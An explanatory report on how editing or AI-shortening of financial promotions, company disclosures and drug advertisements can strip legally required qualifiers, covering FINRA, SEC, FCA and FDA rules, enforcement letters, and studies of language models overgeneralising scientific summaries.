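Under FINRA Rule 2210, broker-dealers' communications may not predict performance or "imply that past performance will recur", as quoted in Carlton Fields' *FINRA Proposes to Permit Performance Projections and Targeted Returns*. The rule has had three exceptions, for invented examples that show how a mathematical principle works, some investment analysis tools, and the price targets in analysts' research. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC approved a fourth exception in October 2026, for projected performance and targeted returns. It takes effect on 1 February 2027, according to FINRA's *Notices*, so the old ban still applies for now.

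This was FINRA's third attempt. A 2017 proposal never took effect. In July 2024, SEC staff approved a version that excluded most retail investors, but the commissioners put it on hold within days. FINRA filed the current version, SR-FINRA-2026-004, in February 2026 and amended it in June.

The new exception requires a firm to have written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that a projection is relevant to the likely finances and objectives of its intended audience. The firm must give that audience enough information to understand the projection's assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep a record of where the projection came from. FINRA intends projections only for investors with the expertise and resources to analyse them. A firm generally can't put one in a mass-market advertisement, because it can't form any expectation about a general audience's finances.

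NASAA (2026), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, objected that the rule's text didn't require investors to have this expertise. FINRA had mentioned it only in its explanation of the proposal, "where it lacks the power of regulation". NASAA also wanted firms to give retail investors projections only alongside a recommendation, because a broker making a recommendation must act in the customer's best interest. It worried about self-directed trading platforms, where firms would argue that they make no recommendation. Savage replied that the content standards and the new conditions would protect customers anyway, and FINRA adopted neither change.

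NASAA's best argument may be that firms can now tailor mass communications to each recipient. FINRA excludes mass audiences because a firm knows nothing about their finances, but a firm that uses customer data to personalise a million messages could claim to know something about every recipient. The messages would appear targeted, but no one would have checked whether the recipients understand projections.

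The second dispute was over the June amendment. FINRA's original text required firms to have a reasonable basis for a projection's assumptions and to keep records supporting them. It also required them to disclose whether the figure was net of expected fees and why actual results might differ. FINRA removed these requirements after industry groups called several of them duplicative or burdensome. Savage argued that the general content standards already gave equivalent protection, and that FINRA could not identify any case in which a projection without a reasonable basis would comply with them. He also thought the fixed disclosures might be too narrow, since some projections need different ones.

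PIABA (2026), a bar association for lawyers who represent investors, answered that keeping the requirements wouldn't burden firms if they were redundant, and that investors needed them if they weren't. It added that FINRA's rules already explicitly require a reasonable basis for price targets and recommendations, in addition to the general standards. It also said investors and regulators can't test a failed projection if the firm kept no record of how it made the projection. The final rule requires a record of the source, which may not be enough to reconstruct the reasoning. IAA (2026), which speaks for investment advisers, supported the removals and wanted FINRA to go further by allowing backtested returns, which are the returns a strategy would have earned if someone had used it in the past.

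An express list is easier to check than a general standard, though FINRA may be right that firms' legal duties are the same under both. With a list, a junior reviewer or a simple program can check whether the words "after fees" are there. Under a general standard, someone has to notice that they are missing and decide whether the omission is misleading. Shortening a text tends to remove phrases like "after fees", and over decades fees can take a large part of an investor's return.

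North Capital, a broker-dealer, argued that stating a return objective isn't a prediction, and called it "draconian" to treat the two alike. Savage answered that the safeguards should cover both, because the audience "may not always understand or appreciate the distinction". A model that changes "we aim for 8% a year" to "we expect 8% a year" strengthens the claim, though if FINRA is right, some readers may already have taken the first version as a forecast.

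Firms registered as both broker-dealers and advisers can reuse some of their Marketing Rule procedures for the new exception. But according to Almazora, the SEC stated in its approval order that disclosures meeting the Marketing Rule won't automatically satisfy Rule 2210.

### The fund promotion under both systems

In pair (b), the original text was "The fund returned 48% over the five years to December 2025. Past performance is no guide to future returns, and you may get back less than you invest." The edit left "The fund returned 48%."

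Both countries have special rules for past returns. The FCA doesn't set the wording of risk warnings for ordinary funds, but its rules on past performance specify what a promotion must convey. In the United States, mutual fund advertisements that quote performance are subject to the SEC's Rule 482, and also to FINRA's rules when a broker-dealer distributes them. Every phrase the model cut helped meet a requirement of one or both systems.

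| Words removed | Britain | United States (mutual fund) |
|---|---|---|
| "over the five years to December 2025" | The promotion must state the period | The advertisement must give average yearly returns over one, five and ten years |
| "Past performance is no guide to future returns" | It must warn prominently that the figures refer to the past and aren't a reliable guide to the future | It must explain that past performance doesn't guarantee future results |
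| "you may get back less than you invest" | It should make clear that capital is at risk | It must explain that returns fluctuate and that shares may be worth less than they cost |

The original wouldn't have met the rules everywhere either. In Britain, it also had to give the source of the figure and, if the 48% was before charges, the effect of those charges. In the United States, a mutual fund couldn't quote the five-year total without the standard average annual returns, including about 8.2% for the five years.

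If the fund were a hedge fund advertised by its adviser, the Marketing Rule would apply instead. Its requirement for one-, five- and ten-year figures doesn't cover private funds, so the SEC would probably rely on the rule's general prohibitions. An advertisement that gave only the 48% figure would present a benefit without the risks and a result without the time period, and both omissions would be hard to defend under those prohibitions.

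A model could make things worse by using the present tense, as headlines often do, and writing "Fund returns 48%". That reads like a standing rate, such as the interest on a savings account, and a broker-dealer that used it would arguably be projecting performance or implying that past performance will recur. The new exception wouldn't apply, because it doesn't cover a line aimed at the general public with no assumptions or risks attached.

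At a broker-dealer, the shortened line is also a new retail communication, so the principal who approved the long version would normally have to approve the short one too. An unauthorised British firm would need an authorised firm to approve the new content.

### Facts, half-truths and silence in company reports

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 is the main American fraud rule for company reports. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits half-truths, which are statements that are misleading because they omit a material fact.

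The Supreme Court defined materiality in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) and applied the definition to Rule 10b-5 in Basic v. Levinson (1988). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would view it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. For uncertain events, courts weigh both the probability and the size of the effect, so a 5% chance of a fine that would bankrupt the company may well be material. Because the total mix includes the rest of the document, a model that cuts a hedge from page 3 may change little for investors if page 40 repeats the hedge in detail, though a company would be unwise to count on this.

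Intent matters here in a way it doesn't in advertising law. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 has to show that the defendant meant to deceive or, as the lower courts generally accept, was reckless. An honest failure to notice a model's edit often wouldn't meet that standard. The SEC, however, can bring some cases over misstatements without proving intent. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter still, making a company liable for misleading statements in a registration statement, the document it files to sell securities to the public, even if the mistake was innocent. Established companies often incorporate their annual reports into these documents by reference, so Section 11 can also apply to a sentence in an annual report.

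British law resembles Rule 10b-5 on this point. Investors in a listed company can claim compensation for a misleading annual report only if a senior manager knew that a statement in it was untrue or misleading, or was reckless as to whether it was.

In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished between a company that says nothing about a subject and one that tells a half-truth. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a high-sulphur fuel oil used by ships. In 2016, the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public filings. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%.

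Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules required Macquarie to discuss known trends of this kind, and that omitting this one was fraud. The Court ruled unanimously that a half-truth can support a private lawsuit under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misstatements, but a pure omission can't, even if the company had a duty to disclose the information. To illustrate the difference, the Court compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who tells their parents only that they had dessert. It didn't decide whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions. The SEC can still pursue companies that leave out required information, and Section 11 covers such omissions in registration statements.

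If a model deletes a whole paragraph on privacy law from a company's report, investors may have no fraud claim under the misstatement rule, provided nothing else in the report becomes misleading. If it keeps only the reassuring half of the paragraph, they may have a claim, even though this edit hides less. A company shortening its report therefore has to worry most about whether the remaining text is misleading.

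### When "we believe" matters

In pair (c), the company wrote "We believe our practices comply with privacy law, though regulators may disagree." The edited version was "Our practices comply with privacy law." The Supreme Court treated the words "we believe" as significant in Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund (2015), a case about nearly the same sentence. An editor would often call them padding, since readers can assume that companies believe what they publish.

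Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers and others complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug makers. Pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11, arguing that the statement was untrue whether or not Omnicare had believed it.

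The Court disagreed. Saying "I think the coffee is hot" doesn't express the certainty that "the coffee is hot" does, so a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A statement of opinion is untrue if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion or if the statement includes a false supporting fact. In the Court's example, a chief executive states a belief that the company's televisions have the best resolution because they use a patented technology. If they don't use it, that part of the statement is false even if the belief is sincere.

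The Court held that an opinion can mislead investors even if it begins with "we believe." A reasonable investor expects an opinion in a registration statement to have some basis that fits the circumstances. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful misleads investors if it doesn't disclose that it never consulted a lawyer, or that it knows the federal government disagrees. It doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, such as one junior lawyer's doubts. Investors also have to read the opinion along with the surrounding hedges and disclaimers. Omnicare was a Section 11 case, but several appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

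The table applies this to pair (c), assuming that the point is material and leaving intent aside.

| Situation | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers reviewed the practices and approved them, but a court later finds that they broke the law | Probably not misleading | Untrue |
| The company never took legal advice, and the practices broke the law | Probably misleading, because investors would assume some legal review | Untrue |
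| A regulator had already told the company that it was breaking the law, and was right | Probably misleading, because "may disagree" hides that the regulator already did | Untrue |

The edit does the most damage in the first situation, where a careful company has a sincere and well-founded opinion. The company did nothing wrong in the original, but the edited version guarantees that every practice is lawful, in a field where courts and regulators regularly surprise good lawyers. If the sentence is in a registration statement, the company can be liable to investors even though nobody intended the change.

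The two cuts in pair (c) also differ in effect. Cutting the final clause leaves "We believe our practices comply with privacy law", which is still an opinion but has lost a hedge that a court would take into account. Cutting "We believe" leaves "Our practices comply with privacy law, though regulators may disagree", which keeps that hedge but opens with a flat claim, so a court could read it as opinion or as fact. Deleting "We believe" changes the claim more, even though the phrase is shorter and looks more like padding.

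### Forecasts and their warnings

Fear of lawsuits could also stop companies from publishing predictions. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 therefore created a safe harbour, which protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements such as sales forecasts. A company can use it if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and includes "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could cause a different result. Most courts have held that the safe harbour also applies, even without good warnings, if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The SEC can still sue. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, audited financial statements and statements by mutual funds, so the fund in pair (b) couldn't use it.

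Suppose a company writes, "We expect sales to grow 10% next year. One customer accounts for 40% of our sales, and its contract ends in June." The second sentence is a meaningful warning because it describes a risk specific to that company. If a model shortens the passage to "We expect sales to grow 10% next year. Actual results may differ", the forecast still comes with a caution, but one that could apply to any company. Members of Congress who negotiated the Act wrote in their report that boilerplate warnings would not be enough.

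A federal appeals court applied this standard in Slayton v. American Express (2010). American Express had lost money on risky bonds, and in May 2001 it said it expected much lower losses for the rest of the year. In July, it announced a charge of more than $800 million. The court found the company's warnings too vague, noting that they had stayed the same while the risks changed. American Express still won, because the investors hadn't shown that it knew the forecast was false. The court also treated the word "expected" as helping to identify the statement as forward-looking. A model that changed "losses are expected to be lower" to "losses will be lower" could therefore weaken that part of the defence.

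Keeping or adding a hedge can also mislead. Facebook warned investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over the warning because it presented something that had happened as only a possibility. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. A model that changes "a breach exposed customer records" to "a breach could expose customer records" makes the sentence less accurate in the same way.

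### When a cut improves the text

Some warnings may be worth deleting, because part of the risk section in a typical annual report is useless. If a company lists 60 risks, including earthquakes and the general state of the economy, readers may miss the one about its largest customer. A model that cuts the other 59 might help investors.

Since 1998, the SEC has required plain English in the risk factors and certain other parts of a prospectus, the document that offers securities to investors. Companies must use short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, and avoid legal jargon and multiple negatives. The SEC also warns against vague boilerplate and repetition that adds length without adding information. In 2020, it told companies to put risks that could apply to any company at the end of the risk factors section, under their own heading, and to add a summary of no more than two pages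 if the section is longer than 15 pages.

In Britain, the FCA says that generic risk warnings can be unnecessary and sometimes confuse or mislead people by distracting them from the risks that matter. Its Consumer Duty may even require firms to cut text if a page has so much on it that customers can't understand it.

These plain-language rules give little support to the edits in pairs (b) and (c), though. They mostly cover how a company expresses a limit, and they don't let it drop one that readers need. "We think we comply with privacy law, but regulators may disagree" is plain enough and loses no meaning. If a regulator has already opened an investigation, the better sentence is longer: "We think we comply with privacy law, but the Irish regulator has been investigating us since March." An instruction only to shorten the text doesn't call for that detail, and the model may not have information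 about the investigation.

A useful test is whether the words tell readers something about this company or product that they couldn't have guessed. "Actual results may differ" fails, unlike the disclosure about the customer with 40% of sales. But some generic warnings are compulsory, and both countries require one about past performance, however familiar it is to fund buyers. A plain version of pair (b) might read, "The fund returned 48% in the five years to December 2025. It may do worse in future, and you could lose money." That is six words shorter than the original and keeps all three limits in some form. The FCA sets no exact wording for the warning, but it requires firms to make clear that past performance isn't a reliable guide. A cautious lawyer would probably doubt that "may do worse" is enough.

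## Rules on drug promotion

Drug promotion can be checked against an official text, the label that the FDA approves for each drug it allows onto the market. A promotion may not make the drug look safer or more widely useful than the label does. Investors who suspect that an annual report has lost a hedge usually have no such text to compare it with. American companies may promote prescription drugs to patients as well as to doctors, whereas Britain and the EU ban advertising them to the public.

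### The label

The label in this sense is the prescribing information, a document for doctors that can run to dozens of pages. The company drafts it and negotiates the wording with the FDA before the agency approves it. It contains the indication, the dose, the contraindications, the warnings and a summary of the trials. Some drugs also come with approved information for patients, or with step-by-step instructions for use.

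Indications contain many qualifiers. Covington, a law firm that summarises the FDA's enforcement letters, quotes the indication for the cancer drug Tevimbra. It covers adults with squamous cell cancer of the oesophagus that surgeons can't remove or that has spread. The tumour must also express a protein called PD-L1, and the drug must be part of first-line treatment, alongside platinum-based chemotherapy. The indication has six limits in one sentence, and an editor who shortens it to "for oesophageal cancer" keeps at most one of them.

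Companies don't have to copy the label's wording into their promotions. They can use plainer language and even add some facts that aren't on the label. But whenever they reword an indication or a warning, the FDA can compare their version with the label.

### Misbranding and fair balance

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any respect. Labelling includes the label itself, brochures, mailings and most other printed or online material that a company produces about its drug. Labelling can be misleading because it omits a fact, if that fact matters in light of the claims or concerns what may happen to people who take the drug. Selling a misbranded drug is an offence even if nobody meant to mislead.

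A separate provision requires advertisements in journals and on television or radio to include a true summary of the drug's side effects, contraindications and effectiveness. The FDA's advertising regulation, 21 CFR 202.1, also requires fair balance, which means an advertisement must present risks in fair proportion to benefits.

The FDA, like the FTC, judges a promotion by its net impression, so a company can't satisfy fair balance by counting words. A brochure with 200 words on benefits and 200 on risks can still fail if the benefits are in large type on the cover and the risks are in small type on the back. *Gimme Shelter*, a review of several 2026 letters by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, concludes that the FDA expects risks to be as clear and prominent as benefits, and that a link to safety information is no substitute for the information itself.

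The regulation also lists 20 practices that make an advertisement misleading and 13 more that may do so. Several of these can result from shortening a text. The edits in this table are invented.

| Practice on the FDA's list | An edit that would do it |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that a drug is useful in more conditions or patients than the evidence shows | "adults with severe asthma" becomes "people with asthma" |
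| Implying that a study represents wider experience with the drug than it does | "in a study of 40 patients at one hospital" becomes "in clinical use" |
| Not disclosing that another treatment may explain the results | "reduced swelling when taken with methotrexate" becomes "reduced swelling" |
| Giving laboratory or animal results a clinical significance nobody has shown | "killed the fungus in laboratory tests" becomes "kills the fungus" |
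| Replacing specific side effects with a general term | "can cause hepatitis and liver failure" becomes "can cause liver problems" |

The last row shows a difficulty in simplifying medical text. Most patients would understand "liver problems," but the phrase omits that the problems could be fatal.

The FDA has asked Congress to write fair balance into the Act itself. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FDA pushes for broader powers* reports that the agency proposed, in its fiscal 2027 budget request, that a drug count as misbranded if an advertisement to consumers lacks fair balance. A critic writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation objected that this would restrict truthful advertising for some of the most rigorously tested products in the world.

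### Risks on television and radio

A broadcast advertisement has no room for the full summary of risks that a magazine can print on the next page. It must still include a "major statement" of the most important side effects and contraindications, but the FDA lets the company make "adequate provision" for the rest by directing people to a website, a phone number or a doctor.

In November 2023, the FDA set five standards for the major statement of a drug's risks. The statement must use language that consumers readily understand, and its audio must be at least as easy to follow as the rest of the advertisement. Nothing else in the advertisement may distract people while the statement runs. On television, the statement must be presented in speech and on-screen text at the same time. The text must be easy to read and match the key phrases in the voiceover, so a model that shortens the script without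 changing the on-screen text could break the rule even if both are accurate.

Dara Katcher Levy, a lawyer who advises drug companies, complains in RAPS's *FDA cracks down on drugs ads* that people confuse the major statement requirement with the adequate provision requirement. The major statement provides fair balance, while adequate provision gets the fuller prescribing information to those who want it.

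*Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda lists a proposal to abolish adequate provision, due for publication in December 2026. Without it, companies would have to fit the whole summary of side effects, contraindications and effectiveness into the broadcast, which Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate "Adequate Provision" Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) describes as commercially unworkable in most cases. Any company that kept advertising would be under great pressure to shorten the summary.

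### Claims that go beyond the label

Suppose the label of a migraine drug gives results at three months, and the company later finishes a sound study lasting a year. In guidance from 2018, the FDA explained when a company may promote information like this, which is consistent with the label but doesn't appear in it. The company has to check three things:

- whether the claim fits the label's conditions of use, including the disease, the patients, the dose and any treatment that must accompany the drug
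- whether it could increase the risk of harm compared with the label
- whether people could still use the drug safely and effectively, in the way the claim suggests, by following the label's directions.

A claim must pass all three of these checks to be consistent with the label. It also needs scientifically and statistically sound evidence, and the company has to disclose the study's important limitations.

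The one-year migraine result might pass, as long as the promotion describes the study accurately. If a model changes "adults who have at least four migraines a month" to "people with migraine", the claim fits the label's conditions of use only if the label covers everyone with migraine. If the model instead drops the note that the study had no placebo group, the claim may still be consistent with the label, but it is now misleading. A reviewer has to check for both errors, but comparing the text with the label will catch only the first.

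### Filing each version

The FDA doesn't approve most drug promotions in advance. Companies send the agency a copy of each promotion, with Form FDA 2253, when they first distribute or publish it. For drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence such as tumour shrinkage, companies generally have to submit promotions at least 30 days before using them.

The filing regulation doesn't specify how much a piece can change before it counts as a new one. But the duty to file arises at first use, and the company hasn't used a reworded claim before. The safe reading is that a version with a new claim, or without an old qualifier, needs its own form. A company could reasonably argue that a banner in a different size doesn't need one. If a model writes 40 versions of an email, the company should probably expect to file all 40.

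Failing to file promotional material with the FDA is a violation in itself. In a 2025 warning letter about Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in some premenopausal women, the FDA objected that the company hadn't filed a social media post by its chief executive, according to Covington. The post also called Addyi "the Sex Pill for Women" and didn't mention its risks or the limits on who should take it.

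Filing a promotion with the FDA doesn't stop the agency from objecting to it later. Sanofi had filed two emails about its antibody Beyfortus before the FDA objected to them in July 2026. The agency then gave Sanofi 15 working days to reply with a list of all Beyfortus promotions containing similar claims and the date each was filed. A company that sends thousands of personalised variants could answer such a request only if it had kept every one.

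### Britain and the European Union

The United States and New Zealand are the only developed countries that let companies advertise prescription drugs freely to the public, according to *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*, an article in the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. Public Citizen, the consumer group that publishes the newsletter, wants the United States to ban this advertising.

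EU Directive 2001/83/EC bans advertising prescription drugs to the public, except in approved vaccination campaigns. Britain's Human Medicines Regulations 2012 do much the same. Companies can still advertise to doctors and pharmacists, but the advertisement must be consistent with the summary of product characteristics, the European counterpart of the American label. It must also present the drug objectively and without exaggeration.

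In MSD Sharp & Dohme v Merckle (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a manufacturer may post a prescription drug's complete, word-for-word package leaflet on its website, where people who look for it can find it. If the company selects or rewrites the information in a way that only an advertising purpose can explain, the text becomes a banned advertisement. A company that used a model to make the leaflet easier to read would have another explanation for the changes, but a rewrite that kept the benefits and omitted half the side effects would be harder to explain.

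The British drug industry's own code of practice requires a qualified signatory, such as a doctor or pharmacist, to certify promotional material in its final form, to which the company will make no further amendments. If an AI model edits the text after sign-off, even harmlessly, the company is using a version nobody has certified.

### The letters since September 2025

The FDA enforces its promotion rules mostly by letter. It sends an untitled letter to allege a violation and ask the company to stop. In more serious cases, it sends a warning letter to threaten further action, such as seizing the product.

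For years the agency sent few of either. The US health department complained that letters had fallen from more than 130 a year in the late 1990s to three in 2023, according to Covington's *FDA and HHS Announce New Measures to Curb Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2025). Hall Render's *A Turning Point for OPDP* (2025) counts five in 2023 and five in 2024. On 9 September 2025, the White House issued a memorandum on drug advertising and the FDA announced a crackdown.

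Counts of the letters that followed vary. According to Covington, the FDA's drug centre issued more than 50 warning letters and more than 50 untitled letters that quarter. Many of the warning letters went to sellers of compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves, so the number for approved drugs is lower. Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, put that number at 72 for all of 2025, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Plausible Options for a FDA Rulemaking on Rx Adverting*.

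In March 2026, the law firm Sidley counted at least nine FDA letters so far that year and projected more than 50 by December (*New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion*, 2026). The pace then slowed a little. Levy and Koblitz (2026) counted 21 untitled letters by 28 July in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, a rate of about 36 a year, or seven times the total for 2024. Letters were still coming in December, when RAPS reported one about a television appearance in which the gymnast Simone Biles discussed the benefits of the drug Zoryve without its risks (*FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*).

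These numbers measure how readily the FDA enforces its rules, so they don't show that drug advertising suddenly got worse in September 2025. In many of that month's letters, the FDA objected to distracting pictures during the major statement or to patients who looked too happy, rather than to wording. The letters most relevant to AI editing are those in which the FDA's objection depended on a particular phrase.

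Beyfortus is the clearest example because the FDA raised only one objection. The drug protects infants from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and it is approved to prevent RSV "lower respiratory tract disease", meaning disease in the lungs and lower airways. Sanofi's emails to health professionals urged them to "help prevent RSV disease in infants". The FDA concluded that this wording suggested protection against RSV disease in general, including in the nose and throat.

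The email gave the full indication further down, under its own heading and with the eligible age groups, but the agency ruled that this didn't correct the impression. Writers routinely shorten a long term to avoid repeating it, and most style guides would approve of "RSV disease". A language model asked to tighten the email might well cut the three missing words unless someone told it that they were part of the indication.

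The FDA thought a video for the TOBI Podhaler, an inhaled antibiotic for people with cystic fibrosis, would lead viewers to believe they needn't follow the instructions carefully. The company, Viatris, had included some information on how to use the product, but patients in the video praised it as quick and portable, and one said that "you can use it anywhere", including in the car on the way to school. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(My FDA, Just Wrote Me) A Letter*, the approved instructions have 23 steps. Patients who don't empty the capsules completely, or who let them get damp, may receive too little of the drug.

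According to Covington, the voiceover in a video for Photofrin, a cancer drug activated with light, told doctors that debridement (removing dead tissue) "may be performed if residual tumor remains". Under the drug's label, debridement is mandatory two to three days after each light treatment, because dead tissue can block the airway. Adding "may" to a claim about benefits makes it more cautious, but here it made a safety requirement sound optional, an error that a program checking only for deleted hedges would miss.

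Covington's summaries of other letters from spring 2026 include several more changes that an editor might make without much thought.

| Drug | In the promotion | What the FDA found missing or obscured |
|---|---|---|
| Adcetris, for lymphoma | An option for adults with "certain" T-cell lymphomas | Which subtypes |
| Alymsys, for several cancers | A list of general cancer types | Which patients, and the chemotherapy they must also have |
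| Nubeqa, for prostate cancer | Side effects "including heart disease and seizure" | That the heart disease can be fatal, and that patients should avoid activities where passing out would be dangerous |
| Niktimvo, for a complication of transplants | 75% of people "experienced a response" | That all 59 responses were partial |
| Lucemyra, for opioid withdrawal | Benefits in plain view | Safety information, which readers could see only by clicking on a heading |

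The qualifier "certain" fails because it indicates a limit without specifying it, so a patient with the wrong subtype of lymphoma could easily assume that the drug is an option. Covington describes a 2025 letter about similar wording for Tevimbra, whose maker had promoted it on video-call backgrounds as approved in "certain upper GI cancers". Replacing a long list with "certain" is an obvious way to shorten an indication, and the result passes any test that only checks whether the claim still has a limit.

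The Alymsys brochure also shows how a warning can lose important information when a company turns it into friendly advice. The brochure told patients to tell their doctor if they were pregnant or planning to be, but left out that the drug can harm a fetus and that patients need contraception during treatment and for six months afterwards. A patient who read only the brochure would know to raise the subject but not why it was urgent. The FDA also complained that some of the brochure's other warnings used medical terms patients probably wouldn't understand, so keeping the label's language unchanged isn't safe either.

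None of the letters described here attributes the wording to AI. Covington's summaries for 2025 mention AI only in connection with medical devices, such as an app promoted as detecting early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The TOBI Podhaler video has a reference number from 2022, which Levy and Koblitz take as a sign that it has been in use since then. If they are right, it probably predates the widespread use of language models in marketing. The letters therefore show which edits the FDA considers unlawful, and nothing about what caused them. (The FDA has no guidance on AI in drug promotion, as a later section explains.)

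### Are the letters right?

An untitled letter contains the agency's allegations. Companies usually change the material instead of going to court, so the main critics are industry lawyers. They have an interest in looser rules, but some of their objections are sound.

Sidley cites an FDA letter alleging that a diabetes drug's video advertisement falsely implied superiority by claiming "the most FDA-approved uses" in its class. In a 2005 letter about the allergy drug Zyrtec, the FDA had considered nearly the same claim, that no other antihistamine was approved to treat more allergies, and said it didn't object to truthful statements about approved indications. A reviewer who relied on the Zyrtec letter would have passed the new advertisement.

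Sidley mentions some evidence for the FDA's position. In the agency's own experiments with a fictitious drug, people who saw a comparison of approved uses were more likely to think the drug worked better. The effect was significant for video advertisements but not for print, and the researchers called for further study. This is thin support for reversing a published position. Sidley also argues that the First Amendment protects truthful commercial speech, and that the FDA needs better evidence before it acts against a true statement for what it supposedly implies.

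Levy and Koblitz complain that the FDA reads claims too literally and dismisses the surrounding context. They doubt that anyone would prescribe Beyfortus based on an email alone, or use an inhaler based on a video. Sheppard Mullin's *What to Watch* (2026) had already noted a run of letters about oversimplified instructions early in the year, and suggested that companies might be able to challenge some of the FDA's interpretations.

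The criticism seems fair for Beyfortus, because the readers were health professionals, the full indication was in the same email, and few paediatricians would have been misled for long. It is much weaker for Photofrin, where the voiceover contradicted a safety instruction. The critics mostly dispute how much the surrounding text can correct. They don't deny that "RSV disease" is broader than the indication, and a company that wants to avoid a letter has to plan for how the FDA will read its claims.

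### The diabetes promotion

In pair (d), the original text was "With diet and exercise, this drug lowers blood sugar in adults with type 2 diabetes. Do not take it if you have severe kidney disease." The model returned "This drug lowers blood sugar in adults with type 2 diabetes." It removed two limits, both of which we assume are on the label.

Cutting "with diet and exercise" broadens the indication because it suggests that the drug is meant to work by itself. The FDA made a similar objection in September 2025 to a television advertisement for the eczema drug Nemluvio, which it thought misleadingly suggested that the drug could be used alone, according to King & Spalding's *Prescription Drugs and Biologics 2025 FDA Advertising & Promotion Enforcement Letters*. The same list includes three advertisements for the type 2 diabetes drug Jardiance, in which the FDA objected that music and busy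 visuals distracted viewers from the indication and its limits. Deleting a limit can hardly be more acceptable to the FDA than distracting viewers from it. The FDA's critics might answer that any doctor would recommend diet and exercise anyway, and the omission is certainly less dangerous than leaving out chemotherapy.

The missing kidney warning is worse because it leaves a benefit with no risk information, which fails fair balance by any measure. Diabetes is also a leading cause of kidney disease, so an unusually large share of this promotion's audience must not take the drug.

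Restoring the warning at the foot of the page probably wouldn't be enough, given how the FDA treated the small print for Adcetris and Alymsys. Softening it into advice to ask a doctor about kidney problems would have the same weakness as the Alymsys pregnancy advice. The original text was also incomplete, since it gave one contraindication and no side effects. A real promotion would also need the drug's name and the fuller risk information for its medium.

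The model could have made the text lawful by cutting more. Under American rules, "reminder" advertisements, which name a drug without saying what it is for, don't have to include risk information unless the drug's label has a boxed warning about serious hazards. An advertisement with just the name and a picture of the packet could run without the kidney warning. Adding "lowers blood sugar" would end the exemption, so a model that inserts a few words about a drug's purpose can create a duty to disclose its risks.

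In Britain and the EU, both versions would be illegal if the company aimed them at the public. In an advertisement to doctors, the long version could be acceptable once the company added the required prescribing information. The short version would still conflict with the approved summary of the drug, even though every word in it is true.

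## Experiments on what language models do to qualifiers

Researchers have tested how language models change claims in research papers, student essays and reports compiled from many documents. The models often made claims broader or more certain than the evidence they were given, though some of the newest ones add caution without being asked. None of these studies had a model rewrite a real advertisement, fund promotion, annual report or drug promotion, so their error rates may not hold for those texts. Summaries of medical trial papers are the closest match, since drug companies base their promotional claims on the same kind of paper.

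### Summaries that broaden the claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts, drawn from a set of 200, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summarised full medical articles. Two specialists then looked in every text for three kinds of broad conclusion:

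- a generic, which describes a whole category with no number or quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a finding in the present tense, which suggests that a result from one sample holds here and now
- a recommendation to do something.

A summary overgeneralised if it contained one of these and the original didn't. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses, the time period and the placebo, and adding the word "safe". A company that copied this into a promotion would have the same kind of trouble as in pair (d) and would also have to defend the safety claim.

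The table gives the results for the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had a broad conclusion before a model processed them. The 100 abstracts from general science journals were a weaker test because 88 already had one.

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
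| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original authors to draw a broad conclusion, though the result for one of them, ChatGPT-4.5, meets only the usual 5% threshold and not the 2.5% that Peters and Chin-Yee set for this analysis. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but that doesn't prove they were faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had twice as many broad conclusions as the originals, and the sample was too small to rule out chance.

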